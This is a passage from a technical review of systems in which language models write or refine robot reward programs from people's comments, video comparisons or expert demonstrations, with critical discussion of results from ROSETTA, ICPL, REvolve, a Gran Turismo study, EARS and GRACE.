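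The coding module turns the plan into a program, using a checklist of advice about rewards. Some of the code translates the comment directly. After the comment "Way too fast. Let's slow it down", the program computed the moving object's speed and subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever the speed exceeded 0.02. For the request to move one target's width to the right, the code shifted the goal by the target's radius plus the ball's radius, which puts the ball just outside the target, touching its edge. A full target width would be two target radii, so this is a looser reading of the request.

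After writing a program for a short task, o1-mini answers a series of verification questions about it and makes corrections. The questions concern mistakes that the researchers had learned to expect:

- Does the code treat an object's position as its centre, and allow for its size?
- Does every target have all three coordinates? Without them, the arm may fly off in the direction that the reward leaves free.
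- Does each stage's reward start before the stage is complete? A reward for moving a bottle to a box gives no guidance if it switches on only once the bottle is there.
- Does any penalty go too far? To slow a robot down, the code should set a limit on speed, because a penalty that grows with all movement may stop it altogether.

Each round of corrections produces another version of the program. ROSETTA generates seven versions per comment and trains policies on at most three. From each training run, it keeps the policy with the highest success rate on the program's own goal. The person watches videos of these policies and picks a favourite, which becomes the starting point for the next comment.

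Responding to even one comment takes a fair amount of computation. Training a policy to place a ball in a bin took 100 million simulated steps, and each comment led to up to three such runs. Eureka's full search takes much more computation, with about 400 programs and 400 training runs by the ROSETTA paper's count, but it aims to perfect a single fixed task.

### Four comments about a ball

The system can easily misinterpret a request for a new goal as a request to change how the robot pursues its current one. In one example, the robot began by pushing a ball to a target. An annotator asked it to push the ball as far right as it could, and it did. When the annotator then asked for the "best spinning motion", the robot still pushed the ball to the right, but spun it as well.

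The third comment suggested that the robot could use its gripper to "just rotate the ball". The grounding module kept the old goal and treated rotation as a way of reaching it. Its version told the robot to rotate the ball directly towards the goal. The paper prints part of the resulting code, with a term of this form:

$$\tanh(\omega)\cdot\tanh(5 v_x)$$

Here $\omega$ is how fast the ball spins and $v_x$ is how fast it travels along one axis. If the ball spins in place, $v_x$ is zero, so the term is zero however fast the ball spins. The annotator was neutral about the new video, with a satisfaction score of 50 out of 100. In the fourth comment, they said they no longer wanted the robot to push the ball to the goal and wanted to see the ball spin in place. The next policy slowly turned the ball by twisting the gripper on top of it, and the score rose to 100.

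Anyone who knew the annotator wanted the ball to stay put could have seen the mistake in that one line of code. The annotator saw only the video, so finding the mistake took another comment and another set of training runs.

### Who commented, and on what

Srivastava and colleagues collected 116 comments, in 35 sequences of two to four, about a simulated Franka Panda arm in five ManiSkill 3 environments. They also ran a small test on a physical arm. Eighty of the comments were about two environments where the policy controlled the arm's motion directly, to push a ball or put one in a bin. The other 36 were about three environments with multi-step tasks, such as stacking cubes or sorting objects into bins. In those, the policy chose among ready-made pick, place and push skills and decided where to apply them.

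The comments came from five annotators, who were recruited through the freelance marketplace Upwork and not chosen for expertise in robotics. Each sequence of comments came from one annotator, who watched videos of two to six seconds, commented, and then judged whether the new policy had done what they asked. A sequence of four comments took two to four days. Volunteer roboticists separately rated how well the generated text and code matched each comment.

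The researchers describe the annotators' language as unconstrained, but their instructions ruled out comments with several goals at once. They also ruled out comments that depend on history, because the reward program had no memory of earlier steps. One person nevertheless asked the gripper to pause 2 cm above a ball and then continue down. The most successful policies paused there and never moved again. The same limitation kept the cube program from counting two seconds.

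For tasks with direct control of the arm, the prompt's staging instructions also told GPT-4o never to ask the robot to release an object, because release is hard to learn. One annotator asked for a release, and the robot kept holding the ball above the bin for two rounds. The researchers attribute the failure to the task having too many steps, but the task would probably have failed anyway because GPT-4o was not allowed to plan a release.

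### Results

Srivastava and colleagues report an average success rate of 87% and human satisfaction of 86% across all the comments.

| Measure | Direct control of the arm | Ready-made skills |
|---|---|---|
| Number of comments | 80 | 36 |
| Experts' rating of the grounding | 95.7% | 80.0% |
| Experts' rating of the stage plan | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Experts' rating of the code | 84.6% | 82.9% |
| Overall semantic match | 78.1% | 78.6% |
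| Success rate on the program's own goal | 89.2% | 82.2% |
| Comments after which the person was more satisfied | 84.8% | 88.8% |
| Satisfaction score (50 is neutral) | 76.4 | 92.4 |

These results are good, given that the system had one attempt at each comment and the people commenting were not writing for a machine. However, each of the three main measures is easier to score well on than it looks.

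Satisfaction here means that the annotator preferred the new video to the previous one. The previous video predated the comment, so even a partial attempt at the request could count as an improvement. Annotators also judged only their favourite of the videos offered. The 86% therefore measures improvement after a comment, and the share of policies that fully did what the annotator wanted may well be lower.

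The overall semantic match figures are the product of the three expert ratings, but they leave out comments that the experts found difficult to interpret. Multiplying the average ratings in the table gives only 71% for direct control and 60% for ready-made skills. This check is rough, because the average of a product need not equal the product of the averages, but it suggests that leaving out the hard comments raised the figures noticeably.

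The success rate measures only optimizability, so it can be high even when the language model has misread the comment.

The system still worked reasonably well after several comments in a row. Success fell from 94.6% after the first comment to 78.1% after the fourth, but the share of comments that left people more satisfied barely changed, at 90.0% and 89.5%. Some of the decline came from people repeating difficult requests, and some from errors in old code that the language model copied into the new program. In one case, a program for picking up an apple set the target 10 cm above it. The first policy trained with this error succeeded anyway, partly by luck. The next program kept the error, and its policy repeatedly reached for the apple without lowering the gripper far enough, scoring zero for both success and satisfaction.

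### Comparison with Eureka and Text2Reward

Srivastava and colleagues compared ROSETTA with Eureka and Text2Reward on another 30 difficult comments. They gave the two baselines the old reward program and the raw comment, ran each method for one round, and had the person choose among the resulting videos. Human satisfaction was 33% higher with ROSETTA than with the baselines.

ROSETTA did much better than Eureka and Text2Reward when a comment changed the task, but they did as well or better when it asked for a better performance of the same task. About 80% of comments changed the task and 25% asked for a better performance of the same one. These add up to more than 100% because some comments did both.

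The comparison of success rates on these task-changing comments is not very informative. ROSETTA could rewrite the code that defines success, while Eureka and Text2Reward were prompted only for a new reward function. If the person wanted the ball in a different bin, the baselines still had to count success by the old bin. The policies shown to people were also selected by success rate, so the old definition may have lowered the baselines' satisfaction scores too. Both baselines were designed to improve a reward for a fixed goal over several rounds. The results are good evidence that this design handles changing goals poorly, but they do not show how the older methods would do if they could redefine success and had more rounds.

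The researchers also removed parts of ROSETTA to see what each contributed:

- Without grounding, the satisfaction score for comments that depended on context fell from 80 to 68, and the share of these comments that left people more satisfied fell from 84.6% to 70%.
- Without staging, the satisfaction score was 22.2% worse overall.
- Without verification questions, the system matched the full version only on corrections, where extra advice about rewards was more of a distraction.

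With only 30 comments divided among several categories, differences such as the one between 84.6% and 70% are based on very few answers. Still, all three removals lowered satisfaction much more than they lowered success rates.

### When success and satisfaction disagree

The version without grounding had high success rates, sometimes higher than the full system's. When a comment was vague or oddly phrased, the later modules often returned a nearly unchanged copy of the old reward program. The agent already did well on that reward, so the success rate stayed high, but the robot did not do what the person had just asked.

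A designer who tracked only success rates would have concluded that grounding was unnecessary. The same failure also occurred in the full system, though less often. Success rates alone don't reveal it, but it is fairly easy to detect by comparing the old and new reward code to see whether the language model changed anything of substance.

The opposite mismatch is harder to diagnose. One annotator asked the robot to push a ball across the table to a spot next to a bin, instead of picking it up and placing it as before. The annotator chose a video of a policy that pushed the ball gently, to almost no effect, and had a measured success rate of zero. The available policies with high success rates all picked up the ball.

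Srivastava and colleagues trace this to several causes. The annotator evidently cared more about pushing than about where the ball ended up, but the comment did not make this clear. The program set a precise target point because agents usually learn to reach a point more easily than a region, but this point was difficult to reach by pushing. The program also penalised an open gripper to discourage picking up the ball, but this penalty, like the speed penalty for the cube, had too small a weight, and the bonus for success outweighed it.

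Only 66% of the policies people picked had the highest success rate among those on offer, and 27% had a success rate below one half. Comments about specific positions led to an average success rate of only 60%, but a satisfaction score of 92. People may not notice or mind that a ball is slightly off the coordinates in the code. In these cases the program's threshold for success was stricter than the person's, and a higher success rate would have mattered little to the person.

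A person's choice can also mislead. The videos lasted a few seconds, and a person who saw a lucky rollout may be satisfied with a policy that usually fails. So a low success rate with a high satisfaction score could mean that the program measured the wrong thing, or that the person saw an unusually good attempt. More rollouts of the same policy would help distinguish the two.

### Comments as labels for a learned reward

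Comments can also shape a reward without being turned into code. In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) use a language model to translate comments into labels for individual states. They train a reward model on these labels, then use a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train the agent on the learned reward.

An earlier poster by the same team, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Text Feedback*, illustrates the translation with a simulated arm that has to bring its fingertip to a target. The language model receives a person's comment, the locations of landmarks and the arm's path. From the comment "Go to the left of the blue point", ChatGPT produces a state that deserves positive reward, with the fingertip to the left of the blue point, the arm's angle left blank and the speed set to zero. The person did not mention speed, so the zero is a guess that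 they want the arm to stop there.

If a user calls a lift too rough, the language model can label the fast states in that rollout as bad, and the network then has to learn from those labels what speed is too fast. A code edit makes the boundary explicit, as the threshold of 0.3 did for the cube, and applies it everywhere. A wrong threshold is easier to find and fix than wrong labels, but a few wrong labels may do less damage if many others are right.

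Labels also carry more information than the choices usually used to train a reward model. A choice between two rollouts provides at most one bit and does not show which part of the better rollout was good. In a comment, an expert can identify a particular state and say what was wrong with it. In studies with human participants, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues found that their reward model accurately approximated the true reward and that agents improved significantly with fewer interactions than baseline methods needed. The reasons that Hwang et al. collect alongside choices, such as "because it avoids collisions", serve a similar purpose.

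A person could read the labels and correct the guess about speed before training, but could not check the finished reward model in the same way. The choice between writing reward code and training a reward model on labels depends partly on whether the feedback can be written as a formula. For example, "slower" takes two lines of code, while "more graceful" may be easier to teach through many labelled examples.

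## Turning comparisons between behaviours into reward code

People can often choose which of two videos shows the behaviour they prefer, even when they can't explain why in a useful comment. The usual way to learn from such choices is to fit a neural reward model, which can take thousands of choices and produces no readable rule. Several newer systems instead use the choices to guide a language model that writes the reward as a program.

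### From a choice to an edit

Suppose a language model writes six reward programs for the cube task and the designer trains a policy on each. A person watches a video of each policy and picks the best, in which the arm lifts the cube smoothly, and the worst, in which it throws the cube. Each video comes from a known program, so the choice also marks one program as good and another as bad. The language model then receives both programs and writes new ones.

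The two programs might differ in three places. The preferred one rewards height only while the gripper holds the cube, subtracts a penalty for speed, and puts a larger weight on reaching. The choice alone does not show which difference mattered, and a neural reward model would need many more choices to learn this. A language model can use background knowledge to guess that the other program's missing grasp condition is the likely problem, because without it the robot can earn the height reward by throwing the cube. The guess may be wrong, but the next set of videos will test it.

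The agent never receives the person's choice as a reward. It trains on the program alone.

### ICPL

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Language to Rewards, built a simple system of this kind called *ICPL*. The name stands for In-Context Preference Learning, because the language model learns the person's preferences from its prompt, without further training. GPT-4 receives the task description and the environment's code and writes six programs. A person picks the best and worst of the six resulting videos, GPT-4 writes six more programs, and this continues for five rounds.

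The prompt also includes information that the system collects automatically. A reward trace lists the value of each reward term at intervals during training. For example, if the speed penalty in a cube program stays at the same value throughout, the agent is not learning anything from it. The prompt includes advice to rescale, rewrite or drop such terms. A second language model describes how each round's winning program differs from the previous winner. The full prompt, printed in the preprint by Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), contains an instruction to modify the good program and not to build on the bad one.

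Yu and colleagues measure human effort in queries, where one query is a comparison between two videos. Finding the best of six takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four, so five rounds take 45. Picking an overall favourite from the five winners takes another four. With $K$ programs per round and $N$ rounds, the total is:

$$Q = N\big[(K-1)+(K-2)\big] + (N-1) = (K-1)\times 2N - 1$$

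For $K=6$ and $N=5$, this is $(6-1)\times 2\times 5-1 = 49$.

### Results with a simulated judge

In most of the experiments, a simulated judge replaced the person and always picked the policies with the highest and lowest benchmark scores. Yu and colleagues compared ICPL with PrefPPO, PEBBLE and SURF, three methods that fit a neural reward model to choices between rollouts, which were also made by a simulated judge. The table gives the best result among these three methods for each number of queries, and higher is better in every row.

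| Task | Reward model, 49 queries | Reward model, 15,000 queries | Programs without feedback | ICPL, 49 queries | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" runs | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 10.86 |
| Humanoid runs | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 9.06 |
| Quadcopter hovers at a point | −0.90 | −0.23 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.023 |
| Robot dog follows commands | −1.34 | −0.73 | −0.016 | −0.007 | −0.003 |
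| Arm opens a cabinet | 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shadow Hand turns an object | 0.26 | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 11.53 |
| Allegro Hand turns an object | 0.20 | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 25.25 |

On two easier tasks, balancing a pole and balancing a ball, every method reached the maximum.

ICPL beat the reward models on all seven tasks in the table, even when those models had about 300 times as many queries. But the reward models started with no knowledge of the task, while GPT-4 had a description of it, the environment's code and whatever it had learned about robotics in training. The column for programs without feedback shows the effect of this knowledge, because the best of the 30 programs GPT-4 wrote per experiment without feedback also beat the reward models with 15,000 queries on every task.

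Most of ICPL's lead over the reward models therefore comes from having a language model write the code. The choices between behaviours add a smaller gain, about 40% for the Shadow Hand and 29% for the ant but only 5% for the Allegro Hand.

ICPL also roughly matched Eureka, although Eureka's prompt includes benchmark scores and ICPL's does not. The simulated judge ranked the policies by those same scores, which makes the result less surprising.

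The scoring method also favours ICPL. Each ICPL score is the highest among 150 trained policies (six per round, five rounds per experiment, five experiments), with each policy scored at its best checkpoint. The reward-model methods also report the best of five experiments, but each experiment trains only one policy. If one program in 50 were excellent, a set of 150 would include an excellent one 95% of the time, and a set of five only 10% of the time.

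Someone who runs ICPL once should therefore expect lower scores than these. The score for the programs without feedback is a fairer comparison, because it is also the best of 150. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the selection and report that ICPL still beats the reward models when they average its scores over rounds.

It is unclear whether the model needs all the information in its prompt. When Yu and colleagues removed the traces, the code differences and the bad program, leaving only the good program and its evaluation, scores for the ant and the two hands barely changed or rose slightly. But the humanoid's score fell from 9.2 to 8.2, and success with the cabinet fell from 100% to 51%. Scores varied a lot between repeats, so this is weak evidence either way. Whether the bad program is needed matters to the person comparing the videos, because finding the worst ones takes 20 of the 49 comparisons.

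### ICPL with real people

Yu and colleagues then replaced the simulated judge with five student volunteers, each on one task. They recruited the students through posters on campus, and none had experience of these tasks. The researchers left out the robot dog because people could not tell from a video whether it was following its commands, and they left out the three tasks that GPT-4 could solve without feedback.

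| Task | Gain over programs without feedback, simulated judge | Gain, real person |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 52.4% | 55.4% |
| Ant | 28.8% | 19.2% |
| Shadow Hand | 39.6% | 13.3% |
| Humanoid | 11.1% | 1.0% |
| Allegro Hand | 4.8% | 1.1% |

The paper reports an average gain of 18.4% with real people, although its figures for the five tasks average 18.0%. Much of this gain comes from the quadcopter. The other four tasks average 8.7%, and two of them improved by only about 1%. The quadcopter's gain is also the least certain, because its distance from the target fell from 0.041 to 0.018 while the standard deviation between repeats was about 0.3.

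Another weakness of the comparison is that GPT-4o wrote the programs in the human trials, while the figures for programs without feedback match those from the earlier GPT-4 experiments. The change of model may account for some of the difference, in either direction.

The preprint describes one volunteer's choices on the humanoid running task. In the first round, the six policies had benchmark scores of 0.6, 2.7, 4.5, 0.2, 2.5 and 5.9. Without knowing these scores, the volunteer ruled out the two worst policies, which mostly spun around, and correctly judged two others to be slow. They then chose the policy that scored 4.5 over the one that scored 5.9, because the robots ran in slightly different directions and the slower one looked faster. They picked the second-best policy again in the fourth round. Even so, the score of the chosen policy rose from 4.5 to 7.0 over the five rounds.

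This kind of noise probably matters more as a search goes on. Terrible policies are easy to spot, but later rounds mostly involve choices between good ones.

The programs this volunteer chose also contain a mistake that the videos could hardly have revealed. With $f$ for the total force in the joints and $T$ for a constant, they compute a "force penalty" of

$$p = e^{-f/T}$$

and subtract a small multiple of it from the reward. But $p$ shrinks as force grows, so the program subtracts less from an agent that uses more force. The penalties for unnatural poses and large actions have the same error, and all three errors survived all five rounds. In the final program, each of these terms can change the reward by at most 0.02 per step, while running at 5 metres per second earns about 93. The errors therefore had almost no effect on how the robot ran, and choices between videos can only correct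 mistakes that affect behaviour.

### The humanoid jump

Yu and colleagues also tested ICPL on a task with no benchmark score, making a humanoid "jump like a real human". The policies often made the robot lift one leg and push off with the other, an odd movement that counts as a jump if the only requirement is to leave the ground. In the first round, the volunteer rejected it and chose a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never got off the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot bent both legs and lowered its upper body before it jumped.

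Twenty other volunteers compared this jump with one from the programs without feedback, and 17 preferred ICPL's. The alternative was strong, because a volunteer had picked it from five experiments with 36 programs each. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would happen only about once in 400 tests. However, the vote compared just two videos, so it cannot show how often ICPL produces a jump that good.

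The people were satisfied with the jump even though part of the successful program rewarded the opposite of what they liked about it. A comment in the round-five code describes one term as encouraging the legs to move from their neutral position. But the term is $e^{-b/0.02}$, where $b$ is the average bend of the leg joints, so it is largest when the legs do not bend at all. The robot bent them anyway, probably because the reward for upward movement was larger. The leg term cannot exceed 1, while the upward term is 1 when the robot stands still and 3.5 on a step in which its torso rises by 5 cm.

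### REvolve and Elo ratings

ICPL and Eureka both build each round on the latest winner. Hazra and colleagues argue that this narrows the search too early, because a program that loses overall may still contain a good reward term. Their system, REvolve, keeps a population of programs divided among 13 groups, called islands. GPT-4 writes 16 programs in each of seven generations. Programs occasionally migrate between islands but otherwise combine only with others on their own island, so an early success cannot take over the whole population.

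After the first generation, GPT-4 produces new programs in two ways, with equal probability:

- In a mutation, it changes one reward term in one parent program. For the cube, it might replace a fixed penalty for moving too fast with one that grows with speed.
- In a crossover, it combines terms from two parents. If one cube program leads to a firm grasp but a rough lift, and another to a gentle lift but a loose grasp, GPT-4 can take the best term from each.

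The system picks fitter programs as parents more often and keeps a new program only if its fitness is at least the average on its island.

The fitness comes from people. They watch pairs of clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better one or declare a tie. REvolve converts these choices into Elo ratings, a system devised for ranking chess players. Every policy starts with a rating of 1500. If policies $A$ and $B$ have ratings $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the expected result for $A$ is:

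$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(\sigma_B-\sigma_A)/400}}$$

After the comparison, $A$'s rating changes by $32\,(f - E_A)$, where $f$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

Suppose $A$ has a rating of 1600 and $B$ has 1500. Then $E_A = 1/(1+10^{-0.25}) \approx 0.64$. If the person prefers $B$, $A$'s rating changes by $32\,(0-0.64) \approx -20.5$, to 1579.5, and $B$'s rises to 1520.5. If the person prefers $A$, $A$ gains only 11.5 points, because the ratings change less when the result is the expected one.

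The formula for $E_A$ is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. REvolve uses it to rate each policy, and the rating also serves as the fitness of the reward function that trained the policy. Calculating the rating takes no neural network, but GPT-4 can't tell from a rating what to change, so REvolve also turns the judges' checkbox comments into sentences in GPT-4's prompt.

Ten volunteers each judged 20 pairs per generation, making 1,400 comparisons over a full search. At 35 seconds per clip, that is about 27 hours of viewing, far more than ICPL needs. But the ratings combine many people's choices, so one person's mistake has a limited effect.

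### REvolve's results

Hazra and colleagues tested REvolve on driving a simulated car, making a humanoid run and making a robot hand open a door. They compared it with Eureka and with an expert-written reward for each task. REvolve and Eureka each had a version with human feedback and one with automatic feedback. A new group of people then compared the best policies in pairs, which gave these Elo ratings:

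| Policy | Driving | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic feedback | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic feedback | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

REvolve with human feedback rated higher than every other trained policy on all three tasks, and the human driver beat it only narrowly. By the Elo formula, its lead of nearly 180 points over the expert-written rewards means people would prefer its policy about 74% of the time. Its lead over its automatic version corresponds to 57% on driving and 60% on the other two tasks. These percentages may be too low, because every policy starts at 1500 and each comparison moves a rating by less than 32 points, so Elo ratings understate real differences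 after only a few comparisons.

The automatic version replaced human choices with a handwritten fitness function, and comments with statistics about the reward terms. The humanoid's fitness, for example, was its average forward speed if it stayed up for 1,000 steps, and zero if it fell. The version with human feedback scored higher on these fitness functions in all three tasks, even though the automatic version was selecting for those scores. Hazra and colleagues suggest that automatic feedback contains too little detail to guide improvements, especially on the humanoid and hand tasks.

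That explanation is plausible, but it depends at least as much on the comments as on the choices. The human version had both, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. GPT-4 also started with considerable guidance. The driving prompt specified a speed of 9 to 10.5 metres per second and a position near the centre of the road, so the judges were refining a fairly complete description of good driving.

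The bigger problem is that Hazra and colleagues had enough compute for only two independent runs, each with a different random seed. One generation of driving policies took 16 high-end graphics processors about 50 hours to train, so a full search took about two weeks. Two runs are too few to establish that a small difference, such as REvolve's 29-point lead over Eureka on the humanoid, is real. REvolve's advantage over expert-written rewards is more convincing because it is large on all three tasks.

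### A model as the judge in Gran Turismo

A vision-language judge could take over much of this viewing. Ma (not the Ma behind Eureka), Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried this in a realistic racing game in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. They asked for an agent that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They compared the resulting agent with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent trained with a reward that experts had refined over a long period.

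In each of four rounds, GPT-4o writes ten reward programs and the system trains agents on five of them. GPT-4.1 compares all ten pairs of these agents, using video and recorded driving data, and a Bradley–Terry model turns its choices into a ranking. One of the paper's authors watches only the top-ranked agent and writes a comment. GPT-4o receives this comment with that agent's reward program and its reward trace.

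To decide which five programs to train, the system checks each program against the judge's choices from earlier rounds. It calculates which clip in each stored pair would earn more reward under the new program. If the program agrees with the judge on $P$ of $n$ pairs, its trajectory alignment coefficient is:

$$\sigma = \frac{2P-n}{n}$$

The score ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement, and random guessing gives about 0. Agreement on eight pairs out of ten gives 0.6. Ma and colleagues found that this check needed about 100 stored pairs to predict the judge's later choices clearly better than chance. Each search had at most 30 pairs by its last round, so the check probably contributed little.

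The full system and two reduced versions each ran ten times. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time colliding or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| Version | Valid agents | Agents that placed better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Model compares agents, person comments on the winner | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One program per round, person comments on it | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
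| Model compares agents, language model writes the comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Removing the person's comments reduced the number of valid agents from ten to three, which is unlikely to be chance. Without the comparisons there were still eight, a difference that could easily be chance. The commenter was also a researcher on the project, and an ordinary player's comments might help less.

To check GPT-4.1's judgements, Ma and colleagues had ten people who knew the game compare pairs of agents without seeing the model's choices. The people agreed with each other 78.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Given both driving data and video, GPT-4.1 agreed with them 74.1% of the time. Its agreement fell to 71.5% with only the driving data and to 63.0% with only the video. The model therefore relied mostly on the driving data, while the people judged from video alone.

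These figures also give a rough idea of how noisy human choices are. Suppose each pair has a right answer and people make mistakes independently. Two people who are each right with probability $p$ agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which equals 78.5% when $p$ is about 88%. By the same reasoning, GPT-4.1 was right about 82% of the time with all its inputs and 67% with video alone. Some of the disagreement may instead reflect different tastes in driving, since "good sportsmanship" has no exact definition.

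Ma and colleagues also found a result that suggests a different use for comparisons. When they changed only the weights in the generated programs to match their best program as closely as possible, the rewards became almost identical to that program's. GPT-4o wrote much the same terms each time, and the programs differed mainly in their weights, which it had set without special tuning.

### Learning only the weights

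A person's choices could set those weights directly. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) does this with a method called EARS. It needs no videos because the person gives preferences between imagined rollouts before any agent has trained.

EARS starts with a structured conversation between two copies of Gemini 3, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They decide which outcomes matter, write a Python function to measure each one, and estimate the range of totals each function could reach over a rollout. The final reward is a weighted sum of these functions, as in most reward programs.

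An imagined rollout is simply a list of totals, one for each function, which EARS draws at random from the estimated ranges. For the cube, the totals might be the number of steps the arm holds the cube at the marker and the number of steps the cube moves too fast. Let each held step be worth 1 and each fast step cost $c$. This cost is the kind of number that a language model had to guess when the user asked for a gentler lift. The person might answer two questions about it:

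- Rollout A has 40 held steps and no fast ones, and rollout B has 60 held steps and 10 fast ones. The person prefers A, so $40 > 60 - 10c$, which means that $c$ is more than 2.
- Rollout C has 60 held steps and 5 fast ones. The person prefers C to A, so $60 - 5c > 40$, which means that $c$ is less than 4.

A good next question compares A with a rollout that has 70 held steps and 10 fast ones, because the answer shows whether $c$ is above or below 3. EARS looks for such questions automatically by generating many pairs that differ in at most two totals and choosing the pair whose ranking varies most across the weights that are still plausible.

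A reader of the finished reward could see which outcomes count and whether each is good or bad, but the weights are harder to interpret. For example, weights of 0.3 on hospital load and 0.1 on lockdown severity mean little until the reader knows that hospital load runs from 0 to 1 and lockdown severity from 0 to 4. In the version of EARS that assumes error-free answers, several sets of weights can also fit the same answers, so an exact weight may be partly arbitrary. The paper does not print a finished reward, so its readability in practice is untested.

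Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on pandemic restrictions, insulin doses for diabetes and self-driving cars on a highway. For each problem, they used two existing reward functions as targets and measured how well the learned reward ranked 500 real rollouts, using the same alignment coefficient as the Gran Turismo study. With 2,000 noisy choices from a simulated judge, EARS scored between 0.71 and 0.94 on the pandemic and diabetes targets. A coefficient of 0.74 means the learned reward and the target rank about 87% of pairs the same way.

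These scores are probably somewhat optimistic. The target functions apply to real rollouts, so the researchers had to fit a separate function to judge imagined ones. They fitted it to the same 500 rollouts they later used for the test.

A second experiment avoided this problem by having Gemini 3 judge the imagined pairs from a written description of the goal, taking the majority of three answers. For a diabetes target that put health first, EARS scored 0.85, while a reward that Gemini 3 wrote directly from the same description scored 0.27. For a traffic target that balanced speed, safe gaps and comfort, EARS scored about zero and the direct method again scored 0.27. Breaking a goal into many small comparisons can therefore help a lot, but it can also lose information in the description.

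No people judged pairs in these experiments, and the researchers did not train agents on the learned rewards, so the results measure how well a reward ranks behaviour but not how well an agent can optimize it. Imagined rollouts may also be physically impossible, such as one in which the arm holds the cube still at the marker on every step while the cube moves too fast on half of them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people could choose sensibly between such rollouts.

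## Expert demonstrations and checks made before training

Training a policy on a reward program can take hours or days, which are wasted if the program is bad enough. In Gran Turismo, Ma and colleagues tried to avoid some of this waste by checking new programs against stored choices between clips. Expert demonstrations allow a similar check without requiring anyone to compare clips. In a fraction of a second, a designer can run the program on recordings of an expert lifting the cube and of an arm waving at random. If the random motion gets a higher reward, the program is almost certainly wrong.

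How much this check catches depends on the recordings. The faulty cube program from earlier used `np.tanh(5 * to_cube)` and so rewarded the arm for moving away from the cube. An expert holding the cube at the marker still earns 7 per step from the lift and hold terms, while an arm that stays far away earns at most 1, so comparing these two recordings does not expose the bug. Comparing two failures does, because an arm that hovers at the cube without gripping it earns about 0 per step and an arm that stays 20 cm away earns 0.76, when the hovering arm should earn more.

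### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. The classical version solves this problem:

$$\max_R \min_\pi \; J(\pi_E, R) - J(\pi, R)$$

$J(\pi, R)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$, and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. For each reward, the inner minimum finds the policy that earns the highest return. The outer maximum then selects a reward under which the expert does at least as well as that policy. Many rewards meet this condition, including one that is zero everywhere, under which all policies earn the same return. Demonstrations alone therefore cannot determine which reward the expert had in mind.

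Two widely used modern methods, GAIL and AIRL, train a neural network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and reward the learner for behaviour the network classifies as the expert's. Both methods often need many demonstrations, and a person cannot read the resulting reward.

### GRACE

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, replaced the network with Python code. The system works in three steps:

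1. A language model looks at states from expert rollouts and writes a first set of reward programs. It can also mark which of these states actually complete the task. The rest then join a set of negative examples, which starts with states from a random policy.
2. The system measures how well each program separates expert states from negative ones. It picks parents from the better programs and shows the language model a parent's code, some states that it scored badly, and the reward it gave them. The language model writes a corrected program, and the best programs survive to the next generation.
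3. An agent trains for a limited time on the best program. Its rollouts join the negative examples, and the search resumes.

The measure of separation comes from AIRL:

$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim S_e}[\log D_r(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim S_n}[\log(1 - D_r(s))], \qquad D_r(s) = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)} + \pi(a|s)}$$

$S_e$ is the set of expert states, $S_n$ is the set of negative states, and $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability the policy assigns to the action taken. If that probability is 0.5, a reward of 2 makes $D_r$ about 0.94 and a reward of −2 makes it about 0.21. So $f$ is highest when expert states have high rewards and negative states have low ones.

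In the paper's example of the search, the task is to go to an object in a grid world. An early program gave the full reward of 100 whenever the agent stood next to the object, even if it faced the other way. A later version gave 100 only if the object was in the cell directly in front of the agent, and otherwise gave $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the distance to the object.

A reward program can separate the states well and still be hard to learn from. In that case, GRACE gives the language model whole expert rollouts with the reward at each step and prompts it to revise the program so that the reward rises steadily. On a task that required opening two doors, agents trained on the first program got stuck, but agents trained on the revised program solved the task.

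### How well GRACE works

The most detailed results come from BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with instructions such as "go to the red ball". Sapora and colleagues used 20 tasks, including three they invented so that the language model could not have seen them. They tested each program's accuracy on rollouts that the search had not used. The ranges below cover searches with one to eight negative rollouts.

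| Expert demonstrations | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46–0.61 |
| 2 | 0.69–0.73 |
| 4 | 0.81–0.89 |
| 8 | 0.95–1.00 |

Eight demonstrations is very few, but the test is fairly easy. The negative rollouts came from an untrained agent, and only the last state of each expert rollout counted as a positive example. A program could therefore do well by recognising a finished task.

The researchers then trained agents on the programs, using the same algorithm that they used with each task's own sparse reward. GRACE's programs matched or beat the task's own reward on 16 of the 20 tasks. They also matched or beat GAIL on all 20, although GAIL had 2,000 demonstrations per task. GAIL had a harder job, however, because its network worked from images while GRACE's code could read the contents of every cell. These are six of the results:

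| Task | Success, task's own reward | Success, GAIL | Success, GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
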